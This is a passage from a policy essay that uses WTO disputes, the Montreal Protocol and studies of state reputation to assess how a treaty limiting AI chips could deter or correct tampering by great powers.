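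China has more often changed the measures that WTO panels ruled against. It had used quotas and duties to limit exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States, the EU and Japan won their case against these limits in 2014, and China removed both in 2015, although it later controlled rare earth exports through licences.

China complied less fully in two other cases. In 2009 the Appellate Body ruled against Chinese restrictions on who could import and distribute foreign films, books and music. China changed most of the rules but not those on films. It settled the film dispute in 2012 by agreeing to admit 34 foreign films a year, up from 20, on terms that gave studios a share of ticket sales. Also in 2012, a panel ruled against China's favourable treatment of UnionPay, its state-backed card network. China was due to comply by July 2013 but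 did not issue the main rules under which foreign companies could apply for a licence until 2015 and 2016. The first licence went to an American Express joint venture in 2020.

Timothy Webster, an American law professor, calls this sort of behaviour "paper compliance". In an abstract published by International Law Reporter (*Webster*, 2013), he accepts that China has a strong record of changing its laws after losing a case, but argues that a new law does not guarantee compliance. The card licences, first issued years after his article, fit his description well.

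Other scholars view China's compliance more favourably. Zhou, in *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, calls China's implementation of rulings impressive and thinks it has led to gradual reform of some complex regulations. He also says that China has sometimes kept an illegal measure until the deadline and then withdrawn it, repeated a breach it had ended, or complied and later introduced new regulations that raised similar concerns. He attributes these problems to gaps in the WTO system.

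The Cato Institute's *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations* distinguishes whether China complies with rulings against it from whether it keeps its WTO obligations in general. On the first question, Bacchus, Lester and Zhu had examined complaints up to 2018 for the institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. They found that China had taken some step towards greater market access in 21 of the 22 concluded cases. The complainant had not pursued the remaining case.

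"Some step" is a much lower standard than full compliance, so Webster and the Cato researchers can both be right. The count includes settlements as well as rulings. It shows that China rarely ignores a complaint, but it doesn't measure how much foreign companies gained. CIBEL (2017), a centre for Chinese business law at the University of New South Wales, recorded 34 disputes against China and 13 that China had brought, so all these judgements rest on a few dozen cases.

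Appeals into the void make later counts of compliance even harder to interpret. If the Dispute Settlement Body never adopts a report, the losing state has not formally failed to comply with it, so governments could refuse more rulings without lowering their official compliance rate.

A more recent test began in February 2022, when the EU complained that Chinese courts were forbidding companies to sue abroad over patents needed for technical standards such as 5G. A court in Wuhan had threatened one patent owner with a fine of a million yuan a day. A panel accepted that China had a policy of issuing these orders but rejected most of the EU's claims. The EU appealed through the interim arrangement and won on 21 July 2025, almost three and a half years after its complaint (JD Supra's *EU v China*).

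China told the WTO that its Supreme People's Court had withdrawn the policy on 23 September 2025, without admitting that the policy had ever existed. In China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026), a specialist on Chinese patent law calls the implementation "partial". He knew of no new orders of this kind since the ruling, but he could not find the court's notice through ordinary searches of its website, and Chinese courts were still publishing material that praised the practice. The European Commission will keep watching because the policy was unwritten, according to EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026).

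By late 2026 China was presenting itself as a defender of the WTO. *China welcomes WTO ruling against Türkiye's vehicle restrictions* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes an official who urged Türkiye to respect a July panel report in China's favour. The two governments then repeatedly postponed the report's adoption so they could negotiate, most recently until 17 December.

But China has also acted outside the rules. It answered the American metal tariffs of 2018 with its own duties without waiting for WTO authorisation. VATupdate's *WTO panel report finds China's additional duties on U.S. imports inconsistent* (2023) records that a panel found these duties illegal in August 2023. China then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. China seems to accept rulings more readily when they require limited changes than when they would leave it unable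 to respond to American pressure.

### What makes a great power give way

The American cases differ most obviously in the size of the complainant's market. The EU, Canada and Mexico buy so much from the United States that their retaliation would have cost American exporters billions of dollars. Antigua had the same legal rights but almost no economic power. Brazil was in between, and its right to suspend patents and copyrights gave it more influence than tariffs alone would have.

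Market size doesn't explain everything, because the United States still rejected rulings in favour of China, a very large market. Arbitrators calculated that China could retaliate against about $3.6 billion of American trade a year in one dispute in 2019, and $645 million in another in 2022. The two countries were already in a tariff war over far larger sums, so the additional threat was small.

Retaliation also works only if it hurts companies that can influence the government that broke the rules. The EU chose exporters whose complaints would reach the White House before an election. American meat producers and food companies feared retaliation by Canada and Mexico, which gave them a clear reason to press Congress over the labels. A government is probably less likely to comply when the affected companies have little influence, or when a popular domestic industry benefits from the breach.

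This could be a serious weakness under a treaty on governed chips. Security officials might decide to tamper in secret, and the car makers or farmers later hurt by retaliation would not have known about the tampering. They could still demand that the government stop, but officials could reply that the country's safety was at stake.

The third difference is national security, which may matter most for AI. In 2003 the United States gave way over steel tariffs that it had defended as temporary help for an industry. After 2018 it refused to give way over similar tariffs, which it defended as a security measure. When China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, the United States again answered that the WTO could not judge national security.

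These comparisons rest on a few cases, and other conditions changed between them. American support for the WTO had fallen by 2018, and in 2003 a government could not have appealed to a court with no judges. The pattern still suggests that a treaty should not contain a broad security exception, since almost any use of advanced AI chips could fall under it.

### How far the comparison extends to chips

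Most trade violations are public. A tariff has to appear in a law or a customs notice, so the parties usually argue about whether a measure is legal and rarely about whether it exists. Chip tampering would be secret, which makes it more like China's unwritten patent policy. The EU needed a panel just to establish that the policy existed.

WTO arbitrators can also estimate lost trade in dollars, which sets a limit on retaliation that both sides can understand. Nobody could estimate the dollar value of a six-month lead in AI in the same way. Arbitrators might instead measure the computing power a violator used illegally and let the other side run the same amount of forbidden work. That would be proportionate, but it would also create a second dangerous system. Retaliatory tariffs hurt consumers in both countries but don't create that kind of danger.

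Trade damage is usually reversible too, at least for companies that survive it. Bush could abolish the steel tariffs in a day. But if a state has trained a powerful model on altered chips, repairing the chips will not remove the model.

The slow pace would be an even greater problem, because a large training run may take several months, while the patent case took more than three years to reach a ruling. WTO retaliation also does not cover past harm. It normally matches the continuing harm and begins only after the losing state has had time to comply, so a state that withdraws its measure on the last permitted day faces no retaliation. The United States kept its steel tariffs for 21 months and faced no authorised retaliation.

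Such a violator keeps the gain *K* from the whole period, and its loss *L* is close to zero. Iklé would have called this restoration. Restoration works for trade because governments mainly want the tariff to end and will trade with each other again the following year. A chip treaty would need interim measures within days, such as suspending access to new chips, and penalties that reflect what the violator has already gained.

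The treaty could still use reverse consensus to adopt findings and authorise penalties. It would have to extend the rule to the appointment of judges and inspectors, or let them stay in office until members chose their successors. It could also make a panel's report final if no appeal court can hear the case within a fixed time. WTO members are now trying to negotiate similar repairs, but the United States can block them.

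## Correction without punishment: the ozone treaty

Tariffs and lost votes put pressure on a state that has broken a rule. According to the managerial view, pressure is usually the wrong remedy, because most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of means to comply, and states can correct them through review, discussion and practical help. The best-known statement of this view is *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993).

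The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, is a good test of whether great powers can face consequences for breaking an agreement. Two countries with vetoes on the UN Security Council have had serious problems under the treaty. Russia missed its main deadline in 1996, and years later scientists traced emissions of a banned gas to eastern China. Both problems were largely corrected, with little punishment.

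### The managerial view and the reply to it

Chayes and Chayes take it as a working assumption that states usually keep their treaties. They reason that governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and that officials then follow the rules out of habit and a sense of obligation. They do not claim to have proved the assumption, because nobody could count the cases. It is unclear, for example, how many times Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should count against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

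They accept that some violations are deliberate but think other causes are more common. One is ambiguity. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, although it had promised the Soviet Union not to deliberately conceal anything from verification. The two governments settled the question by explicitly banning such shelters in their next arms treaty.

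Another cause is lack of capacity. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully reported how much of the main ozone-depleting gases they used. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to produce the figures. Governments also need time to rebuild an industry after signing a treaty.

Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. A treaty can survive many minor violations, just as American police tolerate drivers who go perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. Chayes and Chayes expect states to be stricter about security treaties, where each side relies more heavily on the other's restraint.

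Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in her own district, where budget cuts have reduced orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent, and in a rival district that has made no cuts. She hears similarly few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect everyone to break.

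Downs and his co-authors use "depth of cooperation" to mean how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The prospect of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that a treaty that requires deeper cooperation needs a stronger response to cheating.

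Downs and colleagues also give examples of deliberate cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships in the 1920s and 1930s. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Neither unclear wording nor poverty explains ships of that size. They also cite the battleship *Yamato*, which is a poor example because Japan had left the treaty before it started building the ship.

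Their account of oil pollution is closer to the case of governed chips. For more than twenty years, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged at least three times the legal amount. From 1978, new rules required separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and reduced cargo space. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. This combination of required equipment, easy checks and a costly refusal of service made compliance almost perfect. But the ports were detaining other people's ships, and no foreign official can detain a data centre on a great power's own territory.

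Downs and his co-authors regard the Montreal Protocol as shallow. They cite economists who found it mostly formalized reductions that polluters were already willing to make. This may be true of rich Western countries, but the treaty required Russia's government to close factories it could not afford to replace.

### Russia's missed deadline

The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988 as an industrialised country, with the same duties as Western ones. Russia took over those duties as its economy was collapsing. In May 1995 it told the other parties that it could not stop producing and using certain ozone-depleting substances by 1 January 1996 (Werksman 1996, *Compliance and Transition*). Russia was a major supplier of these substances to other countries, so its failure to comply could cause them to fail too.

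The case went to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten member states that looks for an "amicable solution" and reports to the annual Meeting of the Parties. The committee can take up a case at the request of another member, the treaty's secretariat or the country that is having trouble complying. The Meeting of the Parties can offer assistance, issue a caution, or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and funding.

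In December 1995, over Russia's objections, the parties restricted its exports of ozone-depleting substances and recommended financial help. *Decision VII/18*, published by the UN Environment Programme, which provides the treaty's secretariat, sets out the terms. Russia could still supply industrialised members that belonged to the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, but it had to make sure that they did not re-export the substances. It also had to explain how it would pay for the phase-out and enforce its trade rules, and to report on progress every year. If questions arose about its reports or conduct, aid would depend on settling them with the Implementation Committee.

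This condition gave the committee influence. Russia was too industrialised to qualify for the treaty's own fund, so it turned to the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. According to Werksman, the Facility would support a country in Russia's position only with the endorsement of the Implementation Committee and the secretariat.

The parties formally recorded Russia's noncompliance in 1996 and asked for details of its trade, including the suppliers and recipients (UNEP's *Decision VIII/25*). Russia provided these details and, from July 1996, began to limit its exports to developing countries and former Soviet republics (UNEP's *Decision IX/31*). Its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known group of ozone-depleting gases, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, weighted by the damage each gas does to the ozone layer.

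Those figures come from UNEP's *Decision X/26* of 1998, in which the parties agreed to treat Russia like a member in good standing as long as it met a new timetable. Russia had to end production and use of the main substances by 1 June 2000. The parties also warned that if Russia missed its targets, they would consider measures to cut off the supply of the gases.

Foreign donors offered money to compensate the Russian producers for closing. UNEP's director, Klaus Toepfer, said the closures would remove half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, a related group of gases, according to *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, from the environmental news service edie.

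Russia still missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. It stopped importing and exporting the main substances in March 2000 and closed its CFC production that December. UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*, from 2001, records the missed targets and the parties' appreciation of the closures, and contains no measure to cut off supplies. A year later the parties accepted that Russia's data for 2001 confirmed a complete phase-out (UNEP's *Decision XIV/35*), which came five years late.

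The managerial view explains much of this. Russia reported its own problem, never rejected the treaty's aims, and lacked money at least as much as will. But the help came with conditions and a threat, and Russia objected to the export limits, so it was under pressure as well as being helped. Its shrinking economy probably also reduced demand for these gases. A World Bank evaluation of the project to end Russia's use of them rated the outcome satisfactory but the borrower's performance unsatisfactory, which suggests that money did not remove every difficulty.

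The same approach would be less effective with a rich state. Neither the United States nor China would need foreign aid to stop tampering with chips, so withholding it would not influence them. Access to new chips might serve the same purpose as aid, but only for a state that could not make enough of its own.

The ozone treaty could also survive a five-year delay, although the delay was not harmless. According to UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995), scientists told the meeting that extra CFC production at a fifth of the 1992 level until 2002, falling to zero by 2005, would increase total ozone loss over the next fifty years by about 9 per cent.

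### CFC-11 from eastern China

Manufacturers once widely used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries, including China, to end almost all production by 2010. Old foam and equipment still leak some of the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, reported that emissions of the gas had risen. Measurements at remote stations around the world showed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The researchers calculated that annual emissions had increased by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Leaks from old foam were unlikely to explain the increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

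Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, attributed much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations on islands in South Korea and Japan recorded bursts of the gas when the wind came from certain directions. The researchers used weather models to trace these mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest, because large parts of the world had no suitable station nearby.

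The measurements could not identify the producers. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that eighteen Chinese foam companies had told its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. No evidence showed that the central government had ordered or approved this, though local officials may have overlooked it.

China's environment ministry inspected more than a thousand companies in 2018 and reported illegal CFC-11 at only a few of them. Those few did not seem enough to explain the measured emissions. The authorities also closed illegal workshops and promised better monitoring. The other parties pressed China for information but imposed no penalty.

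In 2021 two studies reported that CFC-11 emissions had fallen again. *A Decline in Global CFC-11 Emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka et al.) estimated that global emissions dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in a single year and were back near their 2008–2012 average. *A Decline in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China* (Park et al.) found that the region's emissions had also returned to their earlier level by 2019.

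The discovery may not fully explain the drop in CFC-11 emissions. Park and colleagues found that emissions of chemicals associated with making CFC-11 declined one or two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. They infer that production fell during 2017 and 2018, so it may have started falling before the first study appeared in May 2018. Some of the illegally produced CFC-11 remains in foam and will leak out for decades.

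### If a government tampered with chips

Outsiders could measure the CFC-11 without China's consent because the wind carried it abroad. Tampering with chips leaves no such trace. A large data centre may be visible from space, but forbidden training can look much like permitted work from outside, and inspectors need the host government's permission to examine the chips. Spies or whistleblowers might reveal the tampering, but a government could dispute their evidence more easily than measurements that scientists in several countries can repeat.

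Even with open measurements, about five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. A state that tampered with its chips could finish a forbidden training run in far less time.

The culprits in China were probably companies, which made correction easier because the government could close them down without admitting to a violation of its own. It may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment. A government might act the same way if a cloud company on its territory altered chips to please a customer. Correction would be harder if the government had ordered the tampering, because it would have to investigate itself.

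Chayes and Chayes draw a similar distinction. To reduce air pollution, a state has to control power companies and drivers, and it may fail despite trying. But only states test nuclear weapons, and every state can refrain from testing them in the atmosphere. A government can also refrain from tampering with its own chips, so lack of capacity cannot excuse it if it does.

The government could still blame a company, repair the chips and stop. Other states might be wise to accept such a story if inspectors could confirm that the tampering had ended and that no forbidden model remained in use. Accepting it would make it easier for the government to stop, though it might also make tampering look less risky in the first place.

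Foam makers had legal substitutes for CFC-11, and cheating saved them only a little money. A government's alternatives to tampering with chips would depend on its motive. If it disabled location reports to keep a military site secret, negotiators might offer another way to monitor the site. If it wanted a forbidden AI model, no permitted model would be a substitute, because the advantage would come from having what its rivals had given up. Such a government might also expect to gain far more than the foam makers did, so a small risk of loss would be less likely to deter it.

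Managerial methods would therefore work better for the everyday problems of a treaty on governed chips than for deliberate tampering by a great power. Chips will fail, and some states will lack the staff to keep good records or will read the rules differently. A treaty could encourage states to report problems early, as Russia did, by offering repairs and more time. To prevent a cheater from passing off tampering as a breakdown, the treaty could require a state to switch off the affected chips and admit inspectors before it received repairs or more time.

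## Reputational cost

If a government is caught tampering with its chips, others might stop believing its promises even if no treaty body penalizes it. Reputational cost is what a state loses because others change what they expect it to do.

Reputational cost is easy to confuse with other consequences. Condemnation is a public statement of disapproval, such as the UN General Assembly's 1986 vote over Nicaragua. It does a state little harm unless governments also trust that state less afterwards. Domestic audience cost is the support leaders lose among their own citizens for breaking an international commitment. Retaliation is the injured side's direct response, such as raising tariffs or resuming forbidden AI training.

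Sanctions can look like a loss of reputation because they often affect areas unrelated to the violation. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, suggest telling them apart by where other governments reduce cooperation. A government that distrusts the violator will cut back where it has the most to lose from another betrayal, while one that wants to coerce the violator will cut back where the violator would suffer most. After chip tampering, a state that insisted on stricter inspections in its next arms treaty with the violator would be protecting itself, while one that banned the violator's cars would be applying pressure. Russia's falling vote in OPCW elections could reflect either motive.

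### Guzman's argument

Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, is the best-known defender of the idea that reputation encourages states to comply with their agreements. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) argues that a state with a good reputation can obtain larger concessions in negotiations because its promises are more credible, so it has a reason to keep a promise even when breaking it would be profitable. States that expect to negotiate many agreements have the most to gain from being trusted, and great powers negotiate a lot of them.

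In Guzman's model, other governments expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as compliance costs it no more than some amount *X*, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount, *Y*. A state's reputation changes when it does something unexpected.

Suppose *X* is 8 and *Y* is 3. If compliance costs 5, a trusted state that cheats will damage its reputation, and a distrusted state that complies will improve its own. If compliance costs 10, nobody expects either state to comply, so cheating does no reputational damage. Guzman gives the example of a country in a civil war that cannot carry out an environmental treaty because parts of its territory are too dangerous for officials.

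The threat of reputational damage may be weakest against the most tempting violations of a treaty on governed chips. Many governments may believe that any great power would cheat if it could gain a decisive lead in AI. Tampering for that purpose would alarm them and might provoke retaliation, but it would not surprise them much, so it might do little to change the violator's reputation. Reputation could do more to discourage small violations, such as switching off location reports to avoid inconvenience.

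Years of clean inspections might raise expectations and make a later violation more damaging. But a patient cheater could also exploit the trust those inspections build. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player builds trust while it has little to gain from cheating, then cheats when the stakes are high.

To deter cheating in the earlier example, the loss had to exceed about 1.1 if the cheater kept nothing after detection and 5.1 if it kept part of its gain. Suppose a state expects future agreements to be worth 20 in total, and exposure would make other states offer terms a tenth worse. The reputational cost would be 2, which would be enough if inspectors found the tampering early, but not if the violator could keep much of its gain.

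### Why the cost may be smaller

The calculation assumes that exposure affects every future agreement, which Downs and Jones think is rare. They argue that states have many reputations, and that a violation should lower expectations only for agreements that similar pressures could lead the state to break and that it values no more than the one it broke.

One example is the United States, which was behind on its UN dues while paying its NATO bills. Officials in each organisation planned around US payments to their own organisation. NATO members also fought together against Yugoslavia in 1999 while the United States and the European Union were quarrelling over the banana trade.

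If exposure damaged only a quarter of the agreements in the numerical example, the reputational cost would fall from 2 to 0.5. That would be too little to deter tampering even if inspectors found it early.

A chip treaty might be an exception, because its members would probably consider it one of their most important agreements. If a government broke it under pressure from a military rival, others could reasonably doubt its promises on nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, though they would have less reason to doubt its promises on fishing. The damage to its reputation would also depend on whom it betrayed. Downs and Jones expect reputation to protect strong states best, because a government that betrays a valuable partner may well betray a less valuable one, but betraying a less valuable partner doesn't imply that it would betray a valuable one. If China deceived only small members of a treaty,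 the United States might not conclude that China would risk deceiving the United States too.

Guzman accepts that states may have several reputations but denies that this makes reputation unimportant. If only a country's conduct in trade affects its reputation in trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more. This is a good reply when a state values future agreements of the same kind. But a government that expected to win the AI race might not care whether anyone would sign another AI treaty with it. Guzman also says that other interests overwhelm the influence of law more often in national security than in trade.

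Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects that states have reputations but governments make the decisions. A president who leaves office in two years will not bear most of the later harm to the country. If leaders counted only half the loss of 2 in the example, they would see a loss of 1, which is slightly too small to deter them. Dictators may care more about the future if they expect to rule for decades, but very little if they fear a coup.

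A new government can also blame its predecessor. Brewster's example is the detention of suspected terrorists at Guantánamo Bay, an American base in Cuba, under President George W. Bush. If other countries attributed the policy to his administration, a successor could repair the damage quite easily. If they attributed it to American voters, repair would take longer. If they thought the American constitution gave any president too much freedom in wartime, repair might require a constitutional change.

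Renshon, Dafoe and Huth suggest in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that reputation attaches most strongly to whoever has the most influence over the relevant decision. In their experiments, countries acquired larger reputations than leaders did, so a change of president would probably not restore all the trust a country lost by tampering. But the tampering might be easier to blame on a former leader if everyone knew he had personally controlled the chip programme.

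Other countries may also need the violator too much to exclude it. Brewster argues that if a large polluter violated the Kyoto Protocol, shutting it out of later climate agreements would harm the climate more than the violation had. An AI agreement would have the same problem. The United States and China would each want the agreement mainly to restrain the other, so neither could replace the other with a more trustworthy partner.

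Brewster's last objection is that Guzman's theory can explain almost any outcome. For example, the theory is consistent with Bush's illegal steel tariffs in 2002 causing either a large loss of American reputation across many kinds of agreement or a tiny loss confined to politically sensitive trade. The theory needs evidence about how people and governments actually respond.

### Experiments on broken promises

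In a survey experiment, researchers give people different versions of an invented story and compare their answers. Michael Tomz, an American political scientist, used one to study domestic audience cost in 2007. He told 1,127 American adults about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher when the president had first threatened to intervene.

Later experiments found weaker or less consistent effects. Stephen Chaudoin asked Americans about breaking a trade agreement and found that people with firm views on trade mostly judged the policy itself, while the broken promise mattered more to people without such views. Adam Chilton found that Americans were somewhat more willing to reform solitary confinement after learning that it violated human rights treaties. But when he and Mila Versteeg told people that torture violated international law,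 support for torture did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

Results are similarly mixed for promises of peace, which resemble an AI agreement more closely. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in 2023 and did not find the same effect.

Leaders can also defend themselves, which many of these invented stories leave out. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, argue that governments contest accusations to protect their image at home, including their reputation for competence and loyalty to their country. An American president might say that altering the chips protected the country from China. Chaudoin's results suggest that people who already supported faster AI development would not object much to the broken promise.

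Foreign criticism may even help the accused government. In experiments in China, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found that American criticism of the country's human rights record could make citizens more satisfied with it, particularly when the criticism looked like an attack by a hostile power. Human rights affect citizens more directly than chip inspections do, so they might react differently to accusations of tampering. But Chinese leaders could plausibly present an American accusation as an attempt to hold back the country's technology.

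A May 2024 experiment comes closer to measuring reputational cost because it asked people about foreign countries. In an online survey, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments. The build-up was the same in both versions, so the difference in ratings shows the effect of the broken commitment.

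| Effect of learning about the broken commitment | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Change in credibility, on a four-point scale | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| Change in the share who thought they would believe future commitments | −18 percentage points | −5 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to work with the government | No statistically significant change | No statistically significant change |

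Americans penalised a rival more than an ally for similar behaviour. If people in other countries do the same, American allies would lose less trust in the United States for tampering than they would in China. A loss of trust did not lead to less cooperation. Someone can doubt China's promises and still think the United States has to deal with China.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro found a comparable effect in 2021, also among Americans. Respondents who learned that China had broken commitments in one dispute rated its assurances in another about 0.3 points less credible on a five-point scale. This suggests some spillover between disputes, but both disputes concerned security, so the result also fits the theory of multiple reputations.

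None of these experiments was about AI, and most participants were ordinary Americans. The experiments can show that exposure changes beliefs under controlled conditions, but not how much a foreign ministry would give up because of those beliefs.

### What happened to unreliable allies

Records of military alliances are better evidence on that question because they show what governments did. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler, 2008) found that a reputation for honouring alliances affects later alliances and disputes. States that had kept their commitments were more likely to find new partners. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi et al., 2012) reached a similar conclusion with data from 1816 to 2000, using a model in which the effect of violations fades over time.

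But unreliable states still find allies. To explain why, Narang and LeVeck's *International reputation and alliance portfolios* examines alliances between 1919 and 2001. It finds that governments tend to put unreliable states into alliances with several members, where one member's failure does less harm. Governments that sign a two-country alliance with an unreliable partner tend to sign more two-country alliances with other states as insurance. Narang and LeVeck also cite research by Michaela Mattes showing that states write more precise terms into alliances with partners that have broken earlier ones.

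The usual result of a bad reputation may be worse terms in later agreements. A great power caught altering its chips might still be able to join the next AI agreement, but the other parties could demand more inspectors or some form of guarantee in advance. They might also refuse to cut their own computing power until it had cut its own.

These studies can't fully separate reputation from other causes. An unstable government may break alliances and also be an unattractive partner for unrelated reasons. There have been few great powers to study, and other states may want their protection badly enough to overlook a great deal. The effect of a violation also depends on how common violations are. *How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) argues that a broken promise is informative only if it distinguishes unreliable states from reliable ones. If several governments had tampered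 with their chips, catching one would reveal less about its reliability, and each might be less embarrassed to continue.

### China and the South China Sea

In 2013 the Philippines began a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China claimed historic rights across most of the South China Sea. It refused to take part in the case and said in advance that it would not accept the result.

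The five arbitrators ruled unanimously on 12 July 2016 that these historic rights had no legal basis where they went beyond the convention. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef. China called the award null and void. It kept the island and continued to patrol the disputed waters.

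The award did little immediate damage to China's relations with the Philippines, which had won the case. President Rodrigo Duterte, who had taken office less than two weeks earlier, set it aside and sought Chinese investment. In 2020 the Philippines joined China and thirteen other countries in signing the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large trade agreement. The Philippines was evidently still willing to rely on Chinese promises about trade, as Downs and Jones would expect.

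Security relations developed differently. Under Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, the Philippines gave American forces access to four more military sites in 2023 and signed a defence agreement with Japan in 2024. These may not be reputational costs of China's rejection of the award, because Chinese ships had also been blocking Philippine vessels and firing water cannon at them, which would have worried the Philippines even without an award.

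Under Guzman's model, China's reputational loss in July 2016 should have been small, because it had already announced that it would reject the ruling. A government that signed a chip treaty, welcomed inspectors and then secretly altered its chips would surprise people more. The ruling was still useful to the Philippines as an authoritative statement of its rights, which a later government could take up again.

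### Russia and the Arctic Sunrise

In September 2013 Russian forces seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged ship, and detained the 30 people on board after the environmental group Greenpeace protested at a Russian oil platform. The Netherlands took Russia to arbitration under the same convention and also asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an urgent order. Russia refused to take part in either case.

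In November that tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and the people in return for a €3.6 million guarantee. Russian courts had already begun granting bail, and an amnesty in December ended the prosecutions. Russia released the ship in 2014 but did not say it was obeying the order. The arbitrators ruled in 2015 that the seizure had been illegal, and in 2017 they set compensation at about €5.4 million plus interest. In May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement under which Russia paid €2.7 million.

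Russia had little to lose by ignoring the award, since the Netherlands couldn't force it to pay. Yet it later paid part of the award, despite having refused to recognise the tribunal. It is unclear from the settlement why. Russia may have valued its reputation in maritime law, where it has large interests, or it may have wanted to remove an irritant from its relations with the Dutch.

The sum was trivial for Russia, and the detainees and the ship were already free. In Guzman's terms, the cost of complying was so low that even a state with a bad reputation might have complied. Russia's compliance is therefore very weak evidence of whether it would give up a military advantage after a similar ruling, and it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than three years later.

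### When the accused state calls the evidence forged

The main facts in both cases, an artificial island and a captured ship, were visible. Altered chips would be much easier to deny. For example, if inspectors published proof that a great power had altered thousands of its chips, its government could reply that the rivals who fund the inspectors had forged the evidence.

An innocent government and a guilty one would both deny the charge, so the denial itself reveals little. What matters is how likely other states think it is that the inspectors would produce such evidence against an honest state. Imagine a neutral government that initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the accused state has tampered. It believes that inspectors would find convincing evidence in 90 per cent of real cases. Its conclusion then depends on how far it trusts the evidence:

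| Chance of similar evidence against an honest state | Estimated chance of tampering after publication |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent, because the neutral government suspects forgery | 27 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 1 per cent, after independent laboratories have checked the chips | 96 per cent |

The evidence against the state might be equally sound in all three rows. But if neutral governments suspect it was forged, they have little reason to change what they expect of the accused state, so the reputational cost is small.

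Third states could check the CFC-11 measurements because the gas had crossed borders. For chips, a treaty would have to arrange for outside checks before any dispute. Inspectors could seal suspect chips in front of the host government's officials and send them to laboratories in several countries, including some outside both rival blocs. They should keep a few sealed chips in reserve, because a thorough examination can destroy a chip. These precautions would also protect an honest state from a false accusation, so refusing them without a good reason would look suspicious.

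Few countries have laboratories that could examine an advanced chip for tampering, and a host government might forbid inspectors to take chips abroad, as American law does with chemical samples. Publishing the full evidence might also reveal trade secrets or show others how to tamper. A treaty could limit access to the details to experts chosen by many different members and allow only their conclusions to be published, but governments without an expert in the group would have to take more on trust.

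A state accused of tampering might choose a better defence than claiming that the evidence was forged. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) tested how a violator's defence affects people's willingness to punish it, using samples of the American public and of diplomatic elites from around the world. According to a summary by PoliSciData, both denials and claims of mitigating circumstances made people less willing to punish the violator. Rebuttals by international organisations worked well against simple denials, but only partly countered claims that circumstances excused the violation or that the law did not apply.

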